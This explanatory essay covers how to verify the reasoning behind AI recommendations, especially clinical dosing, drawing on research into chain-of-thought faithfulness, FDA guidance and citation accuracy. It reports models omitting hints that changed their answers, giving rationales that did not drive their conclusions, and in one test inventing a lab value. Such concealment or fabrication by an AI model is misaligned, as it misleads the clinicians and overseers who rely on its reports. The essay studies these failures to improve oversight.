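# Verifying the Reasoning Behind AI Recommendations

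## What it means to verify the reasoning behind a recommendation

AI systems now recommend diagnoses, drug doses, credit decisions and legal or engineering choices, and they usually give reasons. Verifying a recommendation means checking whether there are good enough grounds to act on it, which may differ from the reasons the system gives. This task falls to whoever is accountable for the decision. In medicine, the physician Sam Ashoo notes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) that the Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians responsible for any harm from their use of AI, while accepting that they may be unable to explain how a system reached its output.

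### One patient, four questions

In an invented example, an AI system recommends the full dose of a fictional drug for a 78-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg. The drug's label allows that dose only when kidney clearance, the amount of blood the kidneys clean each minute, is above 50 mL/min. Doctors usually estimate clearance from age, weight, sex and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. To support the dose, the system cites a guideline and a blood test from eight months ago, which measured the woman's creatinine at 1.1 mg/dL.

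A reviewer can start by checking whether each claim is grounded, meaning supported by identifiable evidence such as a record, a study or a rule. The creatinine value is easy to check because the reviewer can look it up in the laboratory record. The conclusion is harder to check because the dose depends on her creatinine clearance, which the blood test does not give directly. The clearance has to be calculated, and a citation to the test does not support that calculation. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, warns that a fluent explanation can combine many true statements and still end in a claim that the evidence does not support. He asks for a chain that a reviewer can follow from the conclusion back to the measurement, including the points where judgment entered.

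Verifying the reasoning includes checking whether the method and the assumptions fit this patient. Several formulas turn creatinine into clearance, and they can disagree. The system has also assumed that a value from eight months ago describes her kidneys today, which the available evidence does not establish. These are ordinary ways for a medical calculation to fail. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, list such errors, including a formula unsuited to the patient, a creatinine value from the wrong day and a skipped adjustment for sex. Sometimes the reasoning depends on a fact that nobody collected. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of treatment advice that depends on a medication history the system never asked for. Explaining the advice well does not supply that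 history.

Suppose the reviewer accepts the formula and the old blood test. The resulting clearance is still an estimate with a margin of error, and near the cut-off of 50, a small error can change which dose is recommended. So the reviewer also needs to check whether the conclusion reflects that uncertainty. Clinical text often omits it. Mukundan and colleagues describe a summary that changes a "possible drug reaction" to a "drug allergy". *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review, cites a test on 1,200 clinical documents in which models kept the original degree of diagnostic uncertainty in fewer than half of cases. They made some tentative findings sound more certain and hedged some definite ones.

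Whether someone else should check before she takes the drug depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. A hospital might reasonably demand a second opinion on a well-supported recommendation if a mistake would be grave, and skip one on a weakly supported recommendation if a mistake would do little harm. It cannot demand one every time. DeBardeleben expects AI systems in science to produce claims faster than people can check them, so only a small fraction will get human attention and somebody has to decide which.

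### Reading, checking, reproducing and validating

People use the word "verify" for at least four different activities, and the least demanding is reading the explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers in *Justified or Just Convincing?* They gave 19 undergraduates competition-level mathematics questions with answers from a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and asked whether each answer was right. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The experiment was too small for that gap to show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either, at least for readers able to work out the problems themselves. When other AI models judged the answers without room to reason, seeing the justification raised their accuracy from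 55.0% to 84.8%. Explanations seem to help mainly those who can't check the answer independently. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give justifications that were less useful to AI judges for telling right answers from wrong.

Readers may not agree on what an explanation contains. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had people rate 240 model outputs, many of them about naval decisions, on five-point scales. The outputs averaged well above the midpoint for plausibility and for how readily one could act on the advice, but only 2.43 for showing sources, assumptions or reasoning. Raters agreed very little on that last quality (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though agreement was low for the other qualities too.

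Checking the argument means going to the evidence and testing each step. Ashoo says a physician must confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the system attributes to them, that the system has interpreted them properly, and that the conclusion follows from the combined evidence for this particular patient. For the 78-year-old, that means opening the laboratory record and the guideline, checking whether the guideline covers patients like her, and then calculating her dose from her creatinine. Ashoo acknowledges that a physician who does all this has redone much of the original work, which raises the question of how much work the AI saved.

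Reproducing is narrower and more mechanical. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same data, steps, methods and code. Someone who puts the woman's numbers through the system's own formula and gets the same clearance has reproduced the analysis and ruled out an arithmetic error. But the second calculation uses the same stale blood test value, so it can't reveal that the value is out of date. Only new data could reveal that, which here means drawing blood again.

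Validating a system means assessing its general performance rather than its recommendation for this patient. The usual method is outcome validation, which compares the system's past recommendations with what turned out to be correct. A good record is a reason to trust the next recommendation, but Mukundan and colleagues describe limits on what clinical trials can establish. If AI-assisted diagnosis improves outcomes in a trial, that supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the trial tested. Clinicians may have caught the system's mistakes or filled in what it lacked, so the result does not establish that the system would do well alone or that every diagnosis it offered had good grounds.

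### Right for bad reasons, wrong on true facts

These activities can give different verdicts on the same recommendation because a model's reasoning may not support its conclusion, even when the conclusion is correct. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) contains an example. One model gave a mammogram the correct category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for such images. The category was 0, which means that the assessment is incomplete, but the model's written rationale called the exam normal, which corresponds to category 1. Another model also called the exam normal and gave it category 1, which was consistent but wrong. Anyone grading only the answers would have scored the first model higher, even though its rationale contradicted its answer.

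Such contradictions were the exception. On the same task, each of four models gave both a wrong answer and a wrong rationale in most cases, from 56% to 92% depending on the model. A rationale that matches its answer is therefore poor evidence that either is correct.

Wang and colleagues graded medical calculations by checking the formula, the values taken from the patient's notes and the arithmetic separately, whereas earlier practice was to grade only the final answer. Under the new grading, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that drop may come from a stricter rule on rounding, and the model is now old, so the size of the gap is no guide to current systems. But the older grading had clearly accepted correct final answers that relied on a wrong formula or a misread value.

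The reverse failure, a wrong conclusion from true facts, often comes from applying a rule to a case it doesn't cover. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) uses a rule that older adults with a clearance below 30 mL/min should get a reduced dose of the painkiller tramadol. A model recommended the reduced dose for a patient with moderate kidney impairment, whom the rule did not cover. A reviewer who checked only that the rule was genuine and that the patient had the impairment would have approved the error.

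False premises are also hard to spot from the prose. *From Small to Large* (2026) gives an example in which two models of the same family answered one medical exam question with explanations that matched in length, form and confidence. The explanations differed on a single anatomical fact, and the correct answer depended on it.

Outcomes can mislead as well. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a prediction can be correct even when its grounds are inadequate, and that a well-founded forecast of what is probable can be followed by an unlikely result. If the woman takes the full dose and comes to no harm, that does not show the system had good reason to recommend it.

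### Where the reasons come from

Most AI systems that explain themselves in prose run on a language model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first train such a model on billions or trillions of examples, using algorithms that adjust the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. They then refine it with more specialised examples and with rewards for desirable outputs. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, which lets them solve harder problems. The model produces both the recommendation and the stated reasoning by generating text, and no separate component records why it chose the full dose and reports that to the doctor.

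The reasoning an AI system states may not describe how it reached its recommendation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal workings of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another determined the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Faithfulness is how accurately stated reasoning reports what produced the recommendation, and here it was poor, for reasons related to how models learn to explain. Carrying the 1 is still a valid way to add 36 and 59, so a reviewer can confirm that an argument is sound without learning how the system reached its answer.

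In retrieval, a search program picks out passages from guidelines, journals or a patient's record and gives them to the model with the question before it writes. The model can then use facts newer than its training, and a reviewer can read the same passages. The passages may still be the wrong ones. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine what a conventional retrieval system found for 200 medical questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none was. With retrieval, GPT-4o's score for the factual accuracy of whole responses fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. In a later test, better searching and a filter for irrelevant passages improved results with retrieval for all nine models, but the two strongest still did no better than they had without it.

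A system that searches hospital records can make errors directly relevant to the kidney case. In one test in *EHR-MCP* (2025), a model had to fetch a patient's weight and most recent creatinine to calculate clearance. The first date it searched had no creatinine test. In one run, the model widened the date range and found the value. In another run for the same patient, it stopped searching and made up an answer.

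Conventional risk scores, by contrast, use inputs, points and thresholds that their designers fix in advance and publish. On the HEART score for chest pain, for example, 0 to 3 points means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high, and everyone who enters the same findings gets the same total. The question of faithfulness hardly arises, since the calculation is itself the reason for the result. But a score cannot make up for incomplete notes. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, applied five such calculators, including one for kidney clearance, to 584 published case reports and found that only 52% contained enough information to settle the patient's category. For HEART, the figure was 13%. When a finding is missing, a program that follows the rules strictly can stop and ask for it, whereas a language model may treat it as normal and carry on.

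### Five views of verification

People disagree about what a reviewer must do before relying on a recommendation. Some want a competent professional to read the system's reasons and decide independently whether they justify the conclusion. Others want each statement linked to a record, study or rule that actually supports it. A third group wants the decision derived from explicit rules, so that anyone can rerun the derivation and inspect its assumptions and its pivotal conditions, the facts whose change would reverse the result. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) sets such a standard for matching patients to clinical trials. Those who think a track record matters more than reasons would compare the system's earlier recommendations with what proved correct, whatever explanations came with them. Still others consider a recommendation verified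 only after independent experts have tried to find fault with the system's method and assumptions. These experts must be competent, have no stake in the system, and have the power to force a change.

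## The view that a qualified person should see the reasoning and judge it

People who hold this view want a qualified person to judge the reasoning behind an AI recommendation, just as professionals routinely judge one another's. A junior doctor, for example, presents a patient, proposes a diagnosis and explains it, and a senior doctor agrees, objects or asks for another test.

Medical educators already grade this kind of reasoning. Jiang and colleagues describe a scoring tool called IDEA, which rates how well a doctor's note summarises the case, lists possible diagnoses, explains the reasoning and considers alternatives. Raters using the original version agreed only moderately (reliability of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect), but a revised version reached 0.84. Expertise also seems to matter when people judge chatbots' answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues,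 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three chatbots to 30 patients' questions. The physicians rated some chatbots clearly above others, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The panel was small, and the physicians agreed with one another only moderately.

A reviewer also knows things the system doesn't. The doctor treating the 78-year-old may have heard that she has been vomiting all week, which can reduce kidney function, before anyone has entered it in her record. If the system outputs only "full dose", the doctor has to guess whether the vomiting matters to the recommendation. If it also shows that it relied on a creatinine value from eight months ago, the doctor can see that the vomiting is a reason to doubt that value.

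The physician is also responsible for harm from AI advice, and so has a motive to examine it closely and needs some basis for refusing it. A hospital can later ask the physician why they accepted it.

### The legal version in the United States

US law uses this idea to help decide which software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients, if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as laboratory results or practice guidelines. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. Finally, its developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily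 on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued this final guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, so developers may use other ways to let professionals review the basis for a recommendation.

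The FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which professionals should use it and which patients it covers. They should say what information the software needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be. They should also explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data those recommendations are based on and how the software performed in clinical studies, so that professionals can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. For each patient, the output should include the relevant facts and flag what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted values. The advice applies however complex the software is, even if its workings are proprietary. But the FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the details that matter most to the decision first.

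Software that followed this advice would state how recent the 78-year-old's creatinine test must be. It would also show the doctor which test it had used and how the patient's result compared with the condition on the drug's label.

In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The software still fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell what information it took from the patient's record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

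In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device. So does software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, although the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against comparable software that predicts longer-term risk. Urgent software can still be sold, but it may first need clearance or approval, which involves a regulator examining the basis that the doctor has no time to review.

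Much of this was already in the previous version, from 2022. According to the law firm Covington, that version also excluded time-critical software, but under the third criterion. Critics objected that the wording of the law did not support this. The FDA has now moved the exclusion to the fourth criterion, which changes little in practice. The new version also puts more emphasis on making the information usable.

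A larger change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA interpreted the law as requiring a list of options. It has kept that interpretation, but it now says it will not enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how to decide when only one option is appropriate. This matters for the 78-year-old because, near a clearance of 50, it is unclear whether only one dose is appropriate.

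Covington also says the guidance does not address AI. That is a little too strong, since the FDA lists AI and machine learning among the methods a developer might need to describe. But the guidance does not explain how a chatbot that writes its own reasons could meet the fourth criterion. Most of its examples of exempt software match a patient to guidelines, drug labels or published studies, and in those cases the basis shown to the doctor is close to what the software used. A language model can easily list variables as the basis for its recommendation, but those may not be the variables that influenced it.

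### When a stated reason is the real reason

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a model's written reasoning is not enough to explain its answer unless someone has tested that reasoning. They set four requirements for faithfulness. Suppose, for example, that the system writes that it recommends the full dose because the woman's clearance is above 50.

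Causal relevance means that each stated step makes a difference to the answer. One check is to replace a step with its opposite. If the model still recommends the full dose after "above 50" is changed to "below 50", that step was irrelevant. Causal dependence means that the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else. It fails if the model copied the dose from an old prescription in her record. Completeness means that the reasoning discloses every factor critical to the conclusion, though not every internal computation. If both the clearance and the old prescription mattered, complete reasoning mentions both. Soundness means that the steps meet the proper standards for the subject, such as those of logic or law.

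Barez and colleagues call soundness, relevance, dependence and completeness jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Their hesitation is understandable, since soundness concerns whether the reasons justify the conclusion, while the other three concern what caused it. A competent reader can judge whether the reasons justify the conclusion by reading them, but needs an experiment to find out what caused it.

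Many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning without testing whether it is faithful. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depend on the written reasoning being faithful. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

### Planting a hint

In the simplest experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a line stating that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, so the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

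*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reported the best-known early results, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Individual models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of the answers it had changed. A newer DeepSeek model had the highest rate, so the low rates from 2025 are not inherent to language models. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

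The kind of hint mattered too. Across the models, the reasoning acknowledged only 53.9% of hints that appealed to the user's own opinion. A doctor gives a similar hint by mentioning a suspected diagnosis when asking for advice.

Where the researcher looks makes an even bigger difference. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking passages that came before the answers, but in only about 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though a short answer leaves out a lot anyway. Either way, a clinician who saw only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

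Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When they added a hint that pointed to a wrong option, accuracy fell from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 20% for Claude and from 87% to 13% for Gemini. The researchers' keyword search found no mention of the hint in the explanations from ChatGPT or Gemini. It found one in 51 of Claude's 100 explanations, but Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether it mentioned it or not. Disclosing the hint would at least have warned a reader that it might have influenced the answer.

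The same experiment found that the three newer models hardly reacted to a pattern that had influenced older ones. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had shown that when every example in the prompt had its correct answer at the same position in the list of options, models tended to choose that position, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

Hint tests may make models look less faithful than they are. Barez and colleagues cite a similar caution from Zaman and Srivastava, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The caution is well founded, because an explanation that omits the hint may still report other things that contributed to the answer, which makes it incomplete but not false. The scoring is also imprecise. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Afolabi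 and colleagues asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which leaves little room for a full account.

That defence is weaker when the hint is wrong and the model follows it. In the medical test, wrong hints changed 72% to 82% of the answers. An explanation that omits such a hint leaves out the main reason for the answer, so a doctor would read a medical argument for a conclusion that came from the hint. Even if models usually acknowledged the hint, their explanations could still include other reasons that played no part in the answer.

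### Removing a step

A second kind of experiment removes something the model cited and checks whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out the quoted words, one step at a time, and asked again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer, which they took as a sign that the stated steps often did not determine the answer.

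One of their examples shows why the figure is hard to interpret. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare immune disorder. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned the boy's bacterial infections, and the other two clues remained. A good doctor would have kept the same diagnosis. As Jiang and colleagues point out, removing one step at a time cannot distinguish a step the model did not need from one that repeats information in the remaining steps.

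Overall accuracy fell for all three models after the removals. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, which would be a striking sign of empty reasoning, but this compares percentages of groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT had originally answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. Removals made 5% of its correct answers wrong and 31% of its incorrect ones right, which is equivalent to losing about 4.6 correct answers and gaining about 2.5.

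Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly small models and 150 medical exam questions. They asked the models for the key clinical concepts behind each answer, then deleted those concepts from the question one by one. Deleting a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time on average, with rates of 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. They suggest that the models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and then add plausible medical reasons.

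A less worrying explanation fits the same numbers. Several findings usually point to the correct answer, so it stays the same when any one of them is deleted, while a wrong answer may depend on little evidence and change easily. Some answers also change even when nothing is deleted. One of the six models gave its usual answer in only about 73% of identical runs, so some of its answers would have changed after a deletion even if the deleted concept had played no part. Across the six models, the answers that varied most between identical runs were also those that deletions changed most often.

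The models' lists of reasons were also unstable. When Bolla and colleagues repeated the same question, a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Two models that agreed on 94% of the answers shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited, but this is within the range for a single model, so it may not mean that they agreed for different reasons. A reviewer should therefore be careful about treating one list as the model's settled reasons.

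A better design compares how much each fact affects the answer with how much the explanation implies it should. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) did this for 30 medical exam questions, with 50 responses per question from each model. GPT-3.5, already an old model, scored 0.50 for faithfulness, but with so few questions the plausible range was 0.18 to 0.77, too wide to conclude much.

Researchers with access to a model's workings can also intervene inside it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this with five small open models on maths, logic and science questions. They found internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Switching these features off made the model's answer much less likely, while switching off other features chosen at random had little effect. So the written reasoning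 and the direct answer shared some causes, but some of the concepts that mattered most never appeared in the text. Such experiments give stronger evidence than a changed answer does, but a hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually cannot run them.

### Inserting a false argument

A third experiment changes the reasoning but keeps the question the same. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, first recorded how each model reasoned about and answered a problem. They then had another model write a plausible but flawed argument for a specific wrong answer, and placed it at the start of the tested model's thinking. The tested model continued from there, as if it had written the argument itself. Finally, the model that wrote the flawed argument identified which answer each part of the response supported.

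Han and colleagues counted a model as faithful on a problem only if it passed three checks. First, the reasoning and final answer in its original response had to support the same conclusion, or the model had to explain why it had changed its conclusion. Second, its response after an argument was inserted had to pass the same check. Third, the inserted argument had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. They included only cases in which that argument contradicted the model's original reasoning, since otherwise they would not expect a change.

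By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs from 12 open models were unfaithful. The best model passed in 73.3% of cases and the worst in 26.1%. The most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion. For example, a model might continue the flawed argument and then give the right answer without saying the argument was wrong. A reader would then see a correct recommendation with reasons that support a different one.

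Under this definition, however, a model that spots the planted error, explains it and returns to its original conclusion fails the third check because its conclusion did not change. Most people would call that good reasoning. Such cases caused fewer failures than inconsistency did, but they mean the 49.7% figure somewhat overstates the problem.

Training seems to affect the pass rate. Han and colleagues compared versions of two families of small models, some trained only on worked examples and others also trained with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the pass rate fell from 60.1% to 46.3% in one family and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. They suggest that this training rewards a correct final answer in the right format, whether or not the reasoning leads to it. Accuracy was a poor predictor of faithfulness after they adjusted for differences between models and tasks.

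### When faithfulness matters

Together, these experiments show that a reader cannot assume the reasons a model gives are its real ones, though none shows that the stated reasons are usually false. How much this matters depends on how the reader wants to use the reasons.

How the system actually reached its answer matters least when its stated reasons form a complete argument. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, regardless of whether its author found it by insight, luck or copying. Some clinical recommendations can be checked almost as fully. If the drug's label allows the full dose above a clearance of 50, and the doctor has confirmed the woman's age, weight, current creatinine and the choice of formula, the calculation shows whether she meets that condition, however the system reached its answer. Coding and maths had the lowest pass rates in Han and colleagues' experiment, at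 24% and 28%, but reviewers can often test results in these subjects directly.

Most clinical judgements are not like that. Suppose the woman's clearance is 52, she has fallen twice this year, and her illness is dangerous if the dose is too low. The system lists all three facts and recommends the full dose "on balance". The facts may all be true, but they could also support a reduced dose. The recommendation depended on how much weight the system gave each fact, which the explanation does not state. A doctor who accepts it is trusting that the system weighed the facts sensibly. An old prescription in her record could have determined the recommendation instead, as the planted hints did with the answers to the exam questions, and the explanation would not show it.

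Faithfulness also matters when people use a system's explanations to predict its later behaviour. A doctor who has read 20 sensible explanations may conclude that the system accounts for kidney function, but that follows only if kidney function influenced those 20 recommendations. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation may help a doctor check that diagnosis, but the doctor could not use it to anticipate a patient for whom copying gives the wrong answer. Visible reasoning can serve a different purpose, monitoring AI systems for signs of misbehaviour, even when it is incomplete, though evidence from late 2026 shows it becoming less dependable.

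One objection is that human experts rationalise too. Doctors often recognise a condition at a glance and work out the reasons afterwards, and nobody demands proof that a consultant's stated reasons were the real ones. Barez and colleagues give three replies. People in critical jobs face checks against documents and licences, training can teach a model to hide what drives its answers, and researchers may inspect a model's internal workings in ways that would be wrong with a person. The last reply has limited force for now, because they also concede that detailed inspection takes substantial resources and works poorly on large models. The first is more persuasive. A hospital trusts a consultant's unstated judgement mainly because of years of training, supervision and results, and only slightly because of the consultant's explanations. An AI system would need comparable evidence about its judgement,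 which its explanations cannot provide.

The view is most defensible when the reviewer weighs the evidence independently. The doctor treats the system's reasons as a list of points to consider, checks them against the patient and the record, looks for what the list leaves out, and reaches a decision that can be justified without the system. This fits the legal requirement that clinicians should not rely primarily on the software, and it works even if the stated reasons don't reflect how the system reached its recommendation. But it takes time and expertise, and it loses much of the system's benefit where the system's judgement is better than the doctor's.

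## The view that every claim should be traced to its source

The appeal of asking for a source behind every claim is that a reader can check the source, even though the system's written reasons may not be its real ones. If the system writes that a drug's label allows the full dose only above a clearance of 50 mL/min, a doctor, a pharmacist, a hospital's lawyer or the patient's daughter can read the label without knowing how the model works or whether it used the label.

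Checking sources also makes disagreements easier to settle. Two doctors may never agree on whether a recommendation is well reasoned, but if they disagree about what a drug label says, they can read it together. When a claim fails the check, the reviewer can correct it without discarding the rest. Lawyers have long worked this way. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) notes that US attorneys have a professional duty to confirm that an authority supports their claim before they file it.

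Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage when checking sources. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that even an available source does not by itself give readers a real means of checking, since deciding whether a case supports a legal claim can take substantial analysis.

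### From one answer to a list of claims

The check starts by splitting the answer into claims that can be true or false separately. A fluent response can mix well-supported claims with unsupported ones, and *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that a single grade for the whole response cannot show which are which.

The checker then finds the passage that each claim cites. This can take some interpretation, because writers often put one citation after several sentences. Next, the checker decides from the passage alone whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. Otherwise, a true claim with an irrelevant citation would pass. Finally, the checker adds up the results.

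Researchers usually report two totals, which *The Knowledge Layer Model* traces to a 2023 benchmark called ALCE. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Suppose the system justifies the full dose for the 78-year-old with four claims:

| Claim | Source cited | Does the source support it? |
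|---|---|---|
| The label allows the full dose only above a clearance of 50 mL/min | Drug label | Yes |
| Her creatinine measured 1.1 mg/dL eight months ago | Laboratory report | Yes |
| Her clearance is above 50 mL/min | Laboratory report | No, it gives only creatinine |
| Reduced doses often fail in her illness | None | There is nothing to check |

Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. If the system deleted its second citation to the laboratory report, precision would rise to 100% while recall stayed at 50%. This is why researchers report both. Neither measure reflects how much each claim matters. The dose depends on the unsupported claim about her clearance, but an unsupported remark about the colour of the tablets would lower recall just as much.

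The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) describes some measures that compare an answer's citations with a list of expected ones, without checking whether any of the answer's citations support its claims.

### Testing the judge

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so researchers often use a language model to judge whether sources support them. To check the model's judgments, they usually have people label a sample of claims and compare those labels with the model's. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an automatic judge agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time.

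In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) had two people label each of 50 sentences from AI-written research reports, with a third settling disagreements. The model chose the same label as the people, out of six options, for 76% of the sentences. Corrected for chance, its agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the first two people before the third was involved. The model was therefore not far behind a second human reader, although the readers were graduate students rather than specialists in the reports' subjects.

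The main advantage of using a model to grade summaries is speed. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a model that graded summaries of patients' records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about 10 minutes. The model's scores agreed closely with the physicians' scores (0.818 out of 1). But these scores were for whole summaries, and a model can grade a summary much as a doctor would and still misjudge a particular claim in it.

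Planting known errors is a harder test, because it shows what the judge misses. Verma altered real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Some alterations replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and others changed only the page number, so that the citation pointed to a different part of the same judgment. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They usually missed a wrong page because it discussed the same topic.

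A few of those misses may not have been mistakes, since a neighbouring page can also support the same claim. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, which is too little disagreement to explain the results.

Stricter judge models also raised more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages but also rejected 34.9% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4.1% of the valid citations but caught just 36.5% of the wrong pages. Telling the models to verify support on the cited page increased both detection and false alarms. A hospital or law firm that uses such a model has to decide which error it prefers, and a single agreement figure does not help with that decision.

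*The Knowledge Layer Model* concludes that automatic judges can help decide what to look at first, but that high-stakes decisions about whether a source supports a claim require people who follow an explicit scoring guide. It also cites work arguing that judges should score support on a finer scale than yes or no.

### Five ways a citation can fail

A cited source may not exist. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number grows each year. They also planted several kinds of errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors when it could search and work in steps, but it needed about 15 steps per excerpt. Its combined score for detection and false alarms was 55.0%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were false. Invented sources are the easiest failure to rule out, because a database lookup is often enough.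 In 2024, models without web access gave working web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. Leading models that search the web now give working addresses more than 94% of the time.

More often, the source exists but does not contain what the system attributes to it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web search, then retrieved the cited pages and had a model check them. For the leading models, more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant to the claim, but only 39% to 77% supported its facts. A reader who checks only that a page is on topic will therefore often accept a claim the page does not support.

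Unsupported citations became more common when the models could search more. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations with factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the scoring, and no single figure describes how reliable AI citations are. Onweller and colleagues treated each citation as support for all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, which probably penalized some citations for claims they were never meant to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality.

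In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their own sources. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. These models are now old, but the GPT-4o figures show how a moderate error rate per claim can leave a large share of answers with at least one error.

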